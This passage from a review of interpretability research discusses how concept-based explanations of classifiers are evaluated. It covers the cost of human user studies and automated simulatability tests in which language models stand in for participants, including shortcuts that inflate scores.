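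None of the studies reported here tested whether ECLAD or ConceptSHAP helps people predict a model's behavior or find its faults better than saliency maps do. The synthetic-shapes study tested only recognition, and the experts who reviewed ECLAD's textile concepts had no saliency maps to compare them with. None of the studies compared concepts with saliency maps among doctors or inspection engineers who use a network in their work. Adebayo and colleagues used medical networks for their calculations, but their participants judged the dog-breed classifier.

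Cost is not the main obstacle to such studies, at least with online participants. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50, and Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one method with their image grid costs £1,400. Doctors and engineers would be more expensive and harder to recruit.

*ConSim* (2025) presents a cheaper test that replaces the participant with a language model. The language model receives a description of the task, a concept-based explanation of a classifier, and usually some example texts with the classifier's predictions. It then predicts the classifier's output for new texts. As in the fox experiment, the classifier gets half of the test cases wrong.

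*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) broadly reproduced the ranking of concept methods from *ConSim*. Concepts from a sparse autoencoder led to better predictions than no explanation, while those from PCA ranked near the bottom. The researchers also tested explanations that score each word, the text equivalent of a saliency map. Concepts gave the clearest improvement with two of the four language models, though all the gains were small. With a third, Llama-3.1-8B, the pattern was reversed.

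The small gains may reflect the language models more than the explanations. On several datasets, a language model given the class names but no examples or explanations still predicted more than 70 per cent of the classifier's answers, apparently by classifying the texts itself. The classifier was right on only half the texts, so the language model must have shared at least 40 per cent of its mistakes.

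An average score can hide large differences between explanations. For a classifier of professions, one method represented "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another with "scholarship" and "professor". The language model's average score was the same with both methods.

*ConSim* also includes a version that replaces the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so the language model has to work out what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues found that this creates a different shortcut. They tested a made-up explanation that uses the original class names as concepts, so "Class 1" might come with the concept "surgeon". This explanation outperformed every real concept method, although it contains no information about how the classifier works.

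The explanations helped most with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the language model could not easily solve the task without them. The foxes were also easy to confuse, but explanations did not help people tell them apart. Until someone runs the same image task with both people and language models, a good score from a language model is weak evidence that a doctor or an inspector would benefit from the explanations.
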